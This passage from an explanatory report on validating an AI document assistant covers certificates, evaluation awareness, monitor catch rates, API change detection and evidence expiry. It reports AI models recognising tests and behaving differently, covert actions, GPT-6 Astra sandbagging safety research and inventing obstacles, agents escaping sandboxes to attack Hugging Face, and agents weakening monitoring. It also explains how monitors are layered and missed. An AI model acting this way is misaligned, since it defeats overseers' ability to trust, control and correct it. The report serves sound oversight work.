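A mathematical certificate can prove a property of a learned component itself. Suppose a tiny filter calculates the score 2a − 3b + 1 from two input numbers, a and b, and blocks the input if the score is above zero. For a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, the score is 0.8. If an attacker can change each number by at most 0.1, the score can fall by at most 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so it stays above zero. The filter therefore blocks all of the infinitely many inputs in that range.

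A program can carry such ranges through a neural network layer by layer. If the final range doesn't cross the threshold, the certificate proves that the network makes the same decision for every input x′ with |x′ − x| ≤ ε, where x is the original input and ε is the largest permitted change. The ranges tend to widen at each layer, so the calculation may fail to certify a decision that is in fact stable.

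A certificate is useful when the threat is a small change, such as slight noise in a camera image. For text, it might cover replacing a few words with synonyms from a fixed list, but the supplier's hidden paragraph is a much larger change. A certificate also covers only inputs close to one particular input. It guarantees that the decision stays the same for all of them, but that decision may be wrong.

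### Controls that someone has set up wrongly

External enforcement depends on people installing it correctly. Dongol lists seven conditions that a real system must meet before his theorems apply. For example, the model must have no route to its tools except through the monitor, a new session must clear everything the model retains from untrusted text, and outsiders must not be able to write to the sources that the system trusts. An agent with an unmonitored browser breaks the condition on tools. An administrator could easily label a calendar as trusted even though it accepts invitations from outsiders.

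The document assistant could fail in equally ordinary ways. An engineer might connect a new archive through an account that can open every file, or add a mailing list to the permitted recipients without checking who subscribes. If the list included outsiders, the recipient check would work as coded and still let mail reach them.

Even developers of advanced models make such mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Such evaluations rely on the test environment to keep the model's attacks away from outsiders, and in these cases it failed to do so. The company deploying the system should therefore run its script of forbidden calls against the live configuration, using dummy files and outside addresses that it controls, and repeat this after updates.

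## Does the system behave in use as it did under test, and can monitoring tell?

The recipient check works the same way on test messages and real ones. But whether the assistant follows the rule against legal advice depends on what the model writes, and good test results may not carry over to the office. Employees may ask things the testers didn't, or the model may detect the test and answer differently because of it. Monitoring the assistant in use largely avoids the first problem and reduces the second, but monitors miss some violations, and the company needs to know how many.

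### A sepsis model in a different hospital

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals. In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Epic had developed and validated the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015 in three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation.

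*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) used past records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, to compare the model's scores with patients' outcomes. The records covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. At the standard alert threshold, the model caught 33% of the sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct, as cited in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024). The model raised alerts on nearly a fifth of all patients.

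The model's area under the curve was 0.63, meaning that if one patient develops sepsis and another doesn't, the model has a 63% chance of giving the higher score to the one who does. Random scoring would give 0.5. MedCity News (2021) mistakenly reported the figure as the share of patients classified correctly.

Epic's own figures were much better, and not necessarily wrong, because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes while the Michigan researchers used a clinical definition. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, accepted Epic's analysis on its own terms but thought that billing codes defined sepsis too imprecisely to be of much use to patients. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer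 false alarms, would suit doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would also have missed more cases, when the model already missed two-thirds of them.

The model's successor performs better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems and found areas under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92. They suggest that the first model's performance may have suffered partly because it used antibiotic orders as a predictor, since a doctor who orders antibiotics presumably suspects an infection already. Although each system had tuned the new model to its own past patients, the score at which it caught 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have caught fewer cases if it had used Emory's threshold.

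The company with the document assistant could make the same mistake with a supplier's test report. The supplier may have counted only explicit recommendations as legal advice and tested on questions about American employment contracts. A German office might ask about works councils instead, and its lawyers might also object to remarks such as "clauses of this kind are often hard to enforce". That office would have to run its own trials, using its own definition of legal advice.

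### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

The sepsis model computes the same score from the same readings whether or not anybody is studying it. But a language model's input can contain signs of a test, such as an implausible company name or a password left in a convenient place, and these may change its output. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness.

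Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can have a second model search that reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like an evaluation". The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses this measure but warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. To study such cases, researchers have trained a model to add a certain kind of annotation to its code in tests but not in ordinary use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) explains that if the annotation appears and the reasoning doesn't mention a test, the model has recognised the test without saying so.

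Researchers can also ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses this method to measure how well models distinguish test transcripts from records of the institute's own staff using a coding agent. The records also help to identify what makes a test recognisable. If the task itself looks like a test, the model will be just as likely to classify it as one when a real user sets it, so the test still represents real use. If the simulated surroundings look artificial, the result may not carry over to real use.

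A third method is to examine a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on this activity in six models. The probe could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six, with an area under the curve above 0.7 at the best layer. This evidence is limited, because the two sets of prompts presumably also differ in wording and subject, and information inside a model needn't affect what the model does.

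*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a study from OpenAI, found that models showed signs of thinking they were being tested roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment tests as in real traffic. When models continued real conversations instead, the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of that in real traffic. Real traffic also produced some false positives, mostly from people who were informally testing the model or wanted help with school assignments.

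### What recognition does to behaviour

None of these measures shows whether a model acts differently once it has recognised a test. To find out, researchers have to change what the model believes about its situation or compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in similar real cases.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published results on covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that training two models to reason about a written rule against covert actions reduced the rate from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI adds that the models may also have become better at recognising tests, which could account for some of the drop. According to the summary in *A Model Organism for Studying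 Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, inserting or removing reasoning about being tested changed the rate of covert actions, so recognition had some effect on behaviour. It's unclear how much of the improvement would remain in ordinary use.

Newer models appear to recognise tests more often. OpenAI's system card of November 2026, quoted in the thezvi newsletter *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. That finding does not show whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report describes scenarios in which models recognised an evaluation and altered their behaviour, and acknowledges that they may do so more consistently than researchers believe. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to judge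 a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved on a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar situations in real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). This is the opposite of what most people would expect from a model that recognises a test.

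This is probably because the models misjudged what the test was about. A warning in a file can look like a prompt injection, which a well-trained agent should ignore. Models respected the warning 61.3% of the time when they named the right objective in their reasoning, but only 22.8% of the time when they named resistance to injected instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then tested this explanation directly. Telling the models that they were in an evaluation had no significant effect on the success rate, but telling them the right objective raised it and telling them the wrong one lowered it.

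Six models from one developer, with only roughly matched cases, can't establish a general rule. The study does show that a test score can be wrong in either direction, so a company can't correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a safety margin. The scores still have some value because, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out, the models that did better in the test tended to do better in real use too.

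The company can reduce the problem by building its trials from its own employees' past requests. Outside evaluators generally can't do this because, as OpenAI notes, developers seldom share private conversations with them. But the trials would need a simulated e-mail tool to avoid sending real messages, and an unrealistic reply from that tool could reveal that the exchange is a test. Models are also getting better at detecting such flaws, so a simulation that worked on last year's model may not work on the next one.

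### What a monitor records

A monitor examines employees' real requests, so it doesn't depend on a simulation. For each request, the company should log at least who asked, that person's permissions, the files the search component returned, every call to the e-mail tool and the final answer. AI-Native PM's *Testing, evidence, and audit trails*, a guide for product managers, also recommends logging the exact versions of the model, the instructions and the retrieved documents, and what each check blocked or passed. Without these records, nobody can reconstruct months later why the assistant gave a particular answer.

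A program can search this log for violations of the rules on files and e-mail. For the rule on legal advice, checking every answer by hand would cost too much, so a cheap method usually screens them all and a more expensive one examines those the first flags.

OpenAI monitors its own agents with four layers, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI. The first layer screens most of the traffic with probes on the model's internal activity. A second model then reads the recent conversation, the reasoning and the tool calls. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the whole case, and for sensitive work another automated stage compares the transcript with network records before alerting a person. A company that rents a model usually can't place probes inside it and may not see its full reasoning, so it would have to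 rely more on the log of actions and answers.

### What a month without alerts can hide

The document assistant handles 300,000 requests a month. Suppose its monitor raises no alerts in that time. If the monitor caught every violation, the violation rate would be at most 3/n, the usual bound for n requests without a violation. A real monitor catches only a share of violations, s, called its catch rate.

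If each request has a chance p of causing a violation, the chance that it causes one which the monitor catches is s·p. The chance of no alerts in n requests is then

(1 − s·p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−s·p·n).

Setting this to 5% gives s·p·n ≈ 3, and so

p ≤ 3/(s·n).

With s = 0.6 and n = 300,000, the upper bound on p is about one in 60,000. A month without alerts is therefore compatible with an average of up to 5 violations a month. If the average were higher, fewer than one month in 20 would pass without an alert.

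| Catch rate | Violations a month still possible after one silent month | After twelve silent months |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 5 | 0.4 |
| 30% | 10 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 30 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 300 | 25 |

The figures in the middle column don't depend on the number of requests. A busier office has a smaller upper bound on the violation rate per request, but the upper bound on the number of violations in a month when the monitor catches none is still 3/s. If the monitor catches one violation during the month, the 3 becomes about 4.7, so the bound at a catch rate of 60% rises to almost 8.

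The company needs to know s to do this calculation. A supplier who reports that "monitoring has detected no incidents" without giving a catch rate has not given an upper bound.

### Measuring the catch rate

One way to estimate s is to look for violations among the requests that the monitor passed. Suppose the monitor finds 40 cases of legal advice in a month, and lawyers then read a random 5% of the remaining answers, about 15,000, and find two more. Those two suggest about 40 missed cases in total, so the monitor caught roughly half. But finding two cases in the sample is compatible with about 5 to 145 missed ones, so the catch rate could be anywhere between 22% and 89%. For the same reason, OpenAI sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that its probes pass, but that layer is another model, so this sample can't reveal violations that both layers miss.

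Reviewing a sample works badly when violations are rare. If the monitor missed only two in the whole month, a 5% sample would have about a one-in-ten chance of containing either. In that case, the company can plant violations. It might insert answers containing legal advice into the stream of real ones under dummy employees' names, or have a script mail a harmless file to an outside address it controls. Somebody keeps a list of the planted cases hidden from the reviewers and later counts how many led to a confirmed violation.

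If the monitor catches 30 of 50 planted violations, the estimate of s is 60%, but the true catch rate could be as low as 47% at 95% confidence. A month with no alerts would then be compatible with up to about 6.4 violations rather than 5, and because both the catch rate and the violation rate are uncertain, the combined confidence may be only 90%. If the monitor catches 300 of 500, the lower limit on s is about 56% and the bound falls to 5.3 violations. Planting a few hundred cases is probably cheap compared with having lawyers read 15,000 answers every month.

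Planted violations have to resemble real ones, which is harder than planting enough of them. Suppose half of the planted violations are blunt recommendations to sue and half are subtle remarks about what an employee is probably owed. If the monitor catches 95% of the blunt ones and 25% of the subtle ones, its overall catch rate is 60%. But if all the real violations are subtle, a month without alerts is compatible with 12 of them. The company should therefore report a separate catch rate for each boundary and for each kind of violation that its lawyers can distinguish.

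Violations that happened in use are more realistic, but they're a biased sample. OpenAI checked an earlier monitor against incidents that its staff had reported, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. People report what they notice, which is likely to be what a monitor detects too. OpenAI has also replayed the recorded behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In the replay, its current monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped from their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face. Diario TI points out that nobody outside OpenAI has validated this reconstruction. OpenAI had also expanded the monitors in response to that incident, so they should at least be expected to catch it.

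A real case from September is better evidence. A model reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment, and the monitors caught it within 15 minutes. One success doesn't show what share of escapes the monitors catch either, because OpenAI might not know about any they missed.

Guan, Wang and colleagues released test datasets and scoring code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), making monitors easier to compare. A fixed collection like this helps in choosing a monitor, but it can't show the catch rate in this office, for much the same reason that Epic's validation couldn't show the sensitivity in Michigan.

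### Alerts that people learn to ignore

A monitor that flagged every answer would catch every violation, but it would produce too many alerts for anyone to read. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the assistant's answers, reviewers receive about 3,000 false alarms a month. If there are also five real violations that month and the monitor flags four, only about one alert in 750 is correct, and a tired reviewer may well dismiss it along with the others.

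Hospitals have the same difficulty with the newer sepsis model, which recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues found that at the threshold that caught 60% of cases, staff would have had to evaluate between 24 and 69 high scores to find one that was followed by sepsis within four hours. They suggest suppressing repeat alerts on the same patient for a set time, such as eight hours. That would be riskier for the document assistant, because an attacker could set off a harmless alert and then act while further alerts were suppressed.

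The company therefore needs to know the catch rate of the monitor and the reviewers together. If the monitor flags 80% of violations and the reviewers recognise 75% of those, the combined rate is 60%. To measure this, the planted cases should go through to the reviewers, mixed in with the usual false alarms. With a higher alert threshold, the monitor flags fewer violations, but the combined rate may still improve if reviewers, having fewer alerts to check, recognise a large enough share of the violations it does flag.

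### Harms that leave no trace in the log

A monitor will miss some kinds of violation every time, however well it does on planted ones. If the permission lists are out of date, the man who left the merger team can still open the merger files, and a monitor that checks his requests against the same lists will not flag them. If a link in an answer makes an employee's browser send prices to an attacker's server, the assistant's e-mail log will not show it, because the browser sent the message. The log also shows no violation when the assistant works out the pay committee's decision from files that everyone may read.

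A developer can miss a whole kind of failure in this way. OpenAI's researchers noticed that when GPT-6 Astra worked on safety research, it was abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. According to an account quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the monitors hadn't flagged this as misbehaviour, and in most sessions the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform. In a later experiment with matched tasks, the model completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist when the researchers presented the work as safety research and about 16% when they presented it as capabilities work. As thezvi notes, the UK AI Security Institute and others had already been looking for signs that models might sabotage safety research, so a developer could have planted examples of such sabotage. But examples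 in which the model's reasoning stated the intention would probably have been easier to catch than the real cases, so the measured catch rate would have been too high.

Users can reveal failures that the log doesn't show. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses a reasoning model to look for unknown kinds of misbehaviour in people's responses to an AI system's answers. The company could do something similar with complaints and corrections. This would help find answers that annoy the person who asked, but an employee who receives a confidential file by mistake may be glad to have it and not complain.

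### When the monitor itself stops

A monitor may also raise no alerts because it isn't running or has been weakened. The July attack on Hugging Face began during internal evaluations in which OpenAI's monitors for misbehaviour weren't running. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of its internal monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. OpenAI mentions one of the two cases in its later account of how it measures alignment.

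An ordinary outage lowers the catch rate in proportion to its length. If a monitor that normally catches 60% of violations is off for a quarter of the month, it catches 45% overall, and a month without alerts is compatible with 6.7 violations instead of 5. This assumes that violations are no more frequent while the monitor is off. The assumption fails badly if the monitored system can cause the outage, because the worst violations may then go unrecorded. The monitor's settings and logs therefore belong under an account that the assistant can't use, just as the recipient check belongs outside the model.

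Planted violations can reveal an outage as well as measure the monitor's catch rate. If the company plants one each day and the monitor normally catches 60%, four misses in a row would happen by chance only about 2.6% of the time, so somebody should check whether it is still working. A planted case that the monitor normally catches every time, such as a dummy file mailed to a known outside address, would reveal an outage on the first day.

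## How long does evidence last when the system changes?

Suppose the document assistant passed all its trials in March. By September the supplier has replaced the model, somebody has rewritten the standing instructions, and a German office has started using the assistant. The March report is still accurate about the system the testers saw, but nobody uses that system any more.

The second of SC World's four failure patterns is that organisations validate a system when they deploy it but not when they change it. In its example, a document-search system passed validation six months ago and has since gained three repositories and connections to two outside services, but nobody has tested the retrieval limits on the new material. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that stays on file after a change has removed the basis for it, so that the system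 still looks compliant. Of the 262 papers on validation that the review covers, only 14 were mainly about how long evidence remains valid.

### What each change spoils

SC World recommends re-validating only the affected controls after every configuration change. A company therefore has to work out which evidence depends on which parts of the system.

| What changes | Evidence it spoils | Evidence that usually survives |
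|---|---|---|
| Model version | Trials on legal advice, estimates of attack effort, the monitor's catch rate | Tests of the recipient check and the permission check |
| Standing instructions | Mostly the same as for a new model | The same |
| Document store | Retrieval trials, since new files may carry wrong permissions | Tests of the recipient check |
| Tools | Any claim that depends on e-mail being the only way out | Tests of the existing checks, if the new tool can't bypass them |
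| Permissions | Retrieval trials and checks of the permission lists | Trials on legal advice |
| Users | Upper bounds on the violation rate, since the mix of requests is different | Tests of the checks themselves |
| Attackers | Estimates of attack effort | Upper bounds for ordinary use |

The last row is awkward because attackers can improve while everything inside the company stays the same. A change in the test equipment can also affect the results. If the grader that looks for legal advice is a rented model, a new version may change the violation count even though the assistant behaves as before.

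The company can't repeat its trials for every file added to the document store. A program can check each new file's permission list, and the company can run the full retrieval trials only when it adds a repository or a new way of connecting to one.

### Noticing a change that nobody announced

The company knows when it edits its own instructions, but it may not know when the supplier changes the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that degraded some of its models' answers. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

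A company can check for changes in the system by regularly sending it the same prompts and comparing the answers with saved ones. Because the answers vary even when nothing has changed, the company has to use a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two collections of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use 25 prompts and collect about ten answers to each from both the old source and the new one. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same token. If the model is the same, an old answer should match a new one about as well as two old answers match each other. The test statistic is

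D = (average old–old match) + (average new–new match) − 2 × (average old–new match).

If two old answers share 12 tokens on average, two new ones also share 12, and an old and a new one share only 10, then D is 4. To find out whether 4 is unusually large, the program can repeatedly split all the answers at random into two groups and recalculate D. It reports a change if fewer than 5% of these splits give a D of 4 or more.

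In simulations, this test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that someone had compressed a model or added a hidden watermark to its output. When a model had been retrained on computer code, the test could detect the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles, so the test prompts needn't concern the subject of the retraining. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test to audit 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar each. Eleven of the services gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published versions.

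*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports less favorable results. In its experiments, the test detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. The paper also found large differences between copies of the same model running on different software, so a detected difference doesn't prove that a provider has swapped the model.

Some providers also return the probabilities the model gave to its most likely next tokens, which contain much more information than the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 services from 10 providers and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed any of them. Two wouldn't share details and two didn't answer. Checking one service every hour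 this way costs about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. But only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through one large marketplace returned probabilities.

The method in the 2026 paper by Chauvin's group detects changes to a model using only the text it returns. At the lowest randomness setting, a model with a clear favourite for the next token will nearly always produce it, and a slight change to the model won't alter that. If two tokens are almost tied, the model may produce either, because identical requests produce slightly different calculations on shared hardware. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and a prompt that used to produce both tokens now always produces the same one. The group found such prompts for most of the services they tried.

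*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could recognise these odd prompts and send them to the original model, while answering other requests with the cheaper one. The company should therefore also test with prompts that resemble its employees' requests.

### Testing every night

If the company runs a test every night at the usual 5% level, it has about a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a month when nothing changes. An ordinary significance test needs a sample size fixed in advance (*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, 2026), so the company can't avoid this problem by adding each night's answers to one growing sample and retesting it.

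*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a test whose results can be checked any number of times. The test works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and keeps betting that the model has changed. If it hasn't, the gambler can't expect to make money. The test raises an alarm if the gambler reaches $20. When the model hasn't changed, Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm to one in 20, however long the betting continues. For a false-alarm chance of α, the threshold is 1/α. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) also uses this threshold to monitor models over an unlimited period.

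For the document assistant, suppose the company saved a large stock of answers to borderline questions about contracts in March, and 90% of them contained no legal advice. Every night it asks 20 of these questions again and pairs each new answer with an unused old answer to the same question. The grader, which must be the same for both, then checks each pair:

- If only the new answer contains legal advice, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1.5.
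- If only the old answer contains legal advice, it is multiplied by 0.5.
- Otherwise it stays the same.

If the model hasn't changed, the first two outcomes are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1 and the bet is fair. Now suppose the supplier switches to a model that avoids legal advice only 70% of the time. A typical run would look like this:

| Night | Only the new answer has advice | Only the old answer has advice | Money at the end |
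|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | $1.90 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | $10.81 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | $41.05 |

The alarm comes on the third night, after 60 questions.

This is a favourable case because the gambler starts on the night of the switch. A gambler who has already bet through 30 unchanged nights will typically have less than a millionth of a dollar left, and would then need about two weeks to notice the same switch. To avoid this delay, the company can split the dollar into 52 parts and start betting with a new part each week. An average of such bets is still a valid bet, as *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* notes, so the chance of a false alarm over the year remains at most 5%. The alarm would usually come six to eight nights after the switch. A year of this betting requires about 7,300 saved answers, which the company has to collect while the validated model is still available.

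Richter and colleagues use a small neural network to set the bets and add a tolerance setting so that unimportant differences don't raise an alarm. They removed the safety training from three models in stages and tested whether the output had become more toxic. For one model, the test caught nearly 80% of even the smallest changes within 2,000 samples. False alarms stayed below 5%.

### Why the same answers don't mean the same resistance

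If the gambler never gets rich, the company has some evidence that the assistant still answers those questions as it did in March, but much less evidence that it still resists attacks.

The test compares only the answers to the prompts it sends. If someone at the supplier trained the model to obey any message containing a secret phrase, answers to messages without the phrase could stay exactly the same. The supplier might also weaken a filter that acts only on hostile text, and test questions about notice periods would never trigger it. The test may also miss a change that does affect the answers it samples.

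Test evidence can go out of date even if every weight in the model is proven unchanged, because new tools such as the UK AI Security Institute's automated jailbreak search can make the same model easier to attack.

The company can add old attacks to the nightly prompts. If an attack that failed in March now works, the model's resistance has probably fallen and somebody should investigate. If the old attacks all still fail, that is only weak evidence that adaptive attacks would fail too. The test can also raise an alarm when new hardware has shifted the answers without making the model easier to attack. Chauvin and colleagues therefore treat their cheap test as a way to decide when to start a more thorough investigation.

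### Evidence with an expiry date

Once the company knows about a change, it has to decide what to test again. Srivastava (2026) proposes a register for this purpose in *R-BED* (Risk-Based Evaluability Design). For each piece of evidence, the register lists the exact configuration tested, a review date, an optional expiry date and the components the evidence depends on. Whoever writes the record labels each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral.

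When a component changes, the register shows how the change affects the evidence. For a critical component, a major change makes the evidence invalid, a minor change requires a retest, and a patch requires someone to confirm that the evidence still holds. The effect is one step milder for a relevant component and two steps milder for a peripheral one. A claim whose evidence becomes invalid goes back to "unresolved". If the evidence only needs a retest, the company may rely on it until a stated deadline but can't use it to give the system more authority. Permission to operate the system must expire no later than the evidence it depends on.

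Srivastava illustrates this with an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds, using made-up numbers. For claims about a rate, the tester sets the highest acceptable rate in advance, which is 10% in this example.

| Claim | Test | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in a retrieved note can't override the refund policy | 20 planted notes | 3 led to an over-limit refund request | Refuted |
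| A check on the server rejects over-limit refunds | 25 forced attempts | None completed, upper limit 13.7% | Unresolved |
| The same claim, after engineers add a separate authorisation service | 60 forced attempts by an independent reviewer | None completed, upper limit 6.0% | Supported |
| Only the customer concerned can see account data | 60 forced attempts | None succeeded, upper limit 6.0% | Supported |
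| No unauthorised refund is ever completed | No test in realistic use | None | Unresolved |

The limits come from two-sided 95% intervals. The formula that gave the document assistant's upper bounds would give 11.3% and 4.9%, and the verdicts would not change. The last claim is an absolute prohibition, so the agent can't go into general use while that claim is unresolved. Instead, the agent gets a 30-day pilot on 5% of customer requests, in which a human approves refunds.

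The register then shows what later changes would do to the evidence:

| Change | Over-limit refund tests | Monitoring drill | Account-data tests | Drill on speed of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch to the prompt | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Minor change to the account-data control | No effect | No effect | Retest | No effect |
| Minor model update | Retest | No effect | Review | No effect |
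| Major model change | Invalid | Review | Retest | No effect |

This takes less work than repeating every test, but it depends on someone identifying the dependencies correctly. The example seems to get one wrong by listing the model as critical, so that changing the model invalidates the evidence. The authorisation service is supposed to reject over-limit refunds whatever the model outputs, and the testers forced the attempts themselves, so a new model should hardly affect that evidence. Srivastava calls these dependencies illustrative, and this mistake would only mean running another 60 attempts. Omitting a real dependency is worse, because the record then stays valid when it shouldn't. R-BED requires a retest after any change larger than a patch if a record lists no dependencies, but that rule doesn't protect a record that lists four out of five.

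Deciding how large a change is also takes judgement. Deleting the sentence "never give legal advice" from the standing instructions is a small edit that could have a large effect. Twenty harmless edits can add up to a new set of instructions, and Srivastava acknowledges that the register doesn't model this accumulation. The company should probably assume an unannounced change is major until it learns otherwise.

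Srivastava reports no empirical validation and lists seven hypotheses for others to test, including whether reviewers agree on a claim's status, whether independent testers find failures that a team's own tests miss, and whether teams can keep such records at an acceptable cost. None directly addresses whether the register cancels the right evidence after a change, even though the company would rely on that feature here.

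### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses predetermined change control plans for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer specifies the changes it expects to make and the tests each must pass, and the FDA approves the plan in advance. The manufacturer can then make those changes without seeking approval each time. According to Mirto and colleagues, the FDA's guidance on these plans is final, while its guidance on managing such devices throughout their life is still a non-binding draft.

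A company could use R-BED to work out which evidence a change has damaged, and a change control plan to decide beforehand what evidence a change will need. Its plan for the document assistant might allow a new version of the same model if 3,000 recent requests produce no violation and every call in the script of forbidden calls is still blocked. If either test failed, the company would keep the old version. Letting the assistant write and run scripts would fall outside the plan and need a new validation.

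Fixing the pass mark early makes it harder to lower the standard once people want the new version. The plan should also limit the number of attempts. A version with a violation rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a violation and so passing. If the supplier submits ten such versions, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.

Such a plan works only for changes that the company can foresee and control. It doesn't cover a model that the supplier replaces without notice, or new methods of attack. Mirto and colleagues add that regulatory documents are fairly clear about what evidence is expected but much less specific about what should trigger re-validation of an AI agent.

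### Re-validation and the pace of updates

In defence, approval moves much more slowly than updates. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) points out that armed forces buy equipment over decades, while the AI models inside it may need updates within hours. The paper calls for demonstrations of incremental certification between 2027 and 2029, so it isn't yet an established solution.

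The document assistant's case is more manageable, because much of the work is automatic. A hundred copies of the assistant can run 3,000 trials in under three minutes, and the script of forbidden calls is also quick. The human work takes much longer. A lawyer who spends a minute on each of 3,000 answers needs 50 hours, and repeating the four-person attack test takes another 160, so each full re-validation takes 210 hours. Monthly updates would require about 2,500 hours a year, which is more than a full-time job, and weekly updates almost 11,000.

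Chauvin and colleagues found an average of 0.86 suspected changes per service per year in 2025, and 2.2 for the provider with the most. At that rate, the company could repeat the full validation after every unannounced change. Its own edits and the supplier's announced releases are probably more frequent, so it should run the automatic tests after every change and bring in the lawyers and attackers after a major change or an alarm, or when the evidence expires. Badagi and colleagues similarly recommend treating prompts as specifications, recording every version and repeating the prompt tests whenever the model changes.

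The company could also update less often by asking the supplier for a fixed version and switching only after the next one has passed its tests. But Badagi and colleagues warn that suppliers retire old models on their own schedules, and waiting can leave a known weakness unfixed. If a new version fixes a serious weakness, the company may do better to install it at once and turn off the e-mail tool until the tests are finished.

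Frequent updates also limit what the company can learn from ordinary use. If the model changes every month and the count restarts each time, the company never has more than 300,000 requests as evidence about the current version. Even with a perfect monitor and no violations, the upper bound never falls below three violations a month, or 36 a year, however long the assistant has been running. Evidence from earlier versions could lower this bound only if the company can argue that the new version behaves like the old ones, which each update puts in doubt.

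Moving a boundary outside the model avoids much of this work. The evidence for the recipient check lasts until somebody edits the check or its list, or gives the assistant another way to send messages.

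## What do auditors, supervisors and laws already accept as evidence?

The company may want somebody outside the project to judge its evidence about the document assistant. Auditors, security officials and bank supervisors were judging controls long before language models existed, and they mostly treat looking for faults and showing that a control keeps working as separate jobs. Their methods suit the recipient check well but are harder to apply to the rule against legal advice, because the methods tend to rely on small samples and on systems changing slowly.

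### Seven established forms of evidence

The first three rows of the table are entries in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue from which US federal agencies choose their controls. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on a service provider's controls. Limited and reasonable assurance are the two strengths of opinion under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements.

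| Form | What the assessor examines | Who judges | What a good result doesn't promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test (CA-8) | Whatever the attackers manage to try within the agreed time and rules | Skilled testers, from inside or outside | That a longer or better-equipped attack would fail |
| Control assessment (CA-2) | The controls listed in an approved plan | An assessor whom the organisation selects | That the controls still work after a change |
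| Continuous monitoring (CA-7) | Measurements the organisation has chosen, at intervals it has chosen | Its own staff or independent assessors | That nothing goes wrong where nobody measures |
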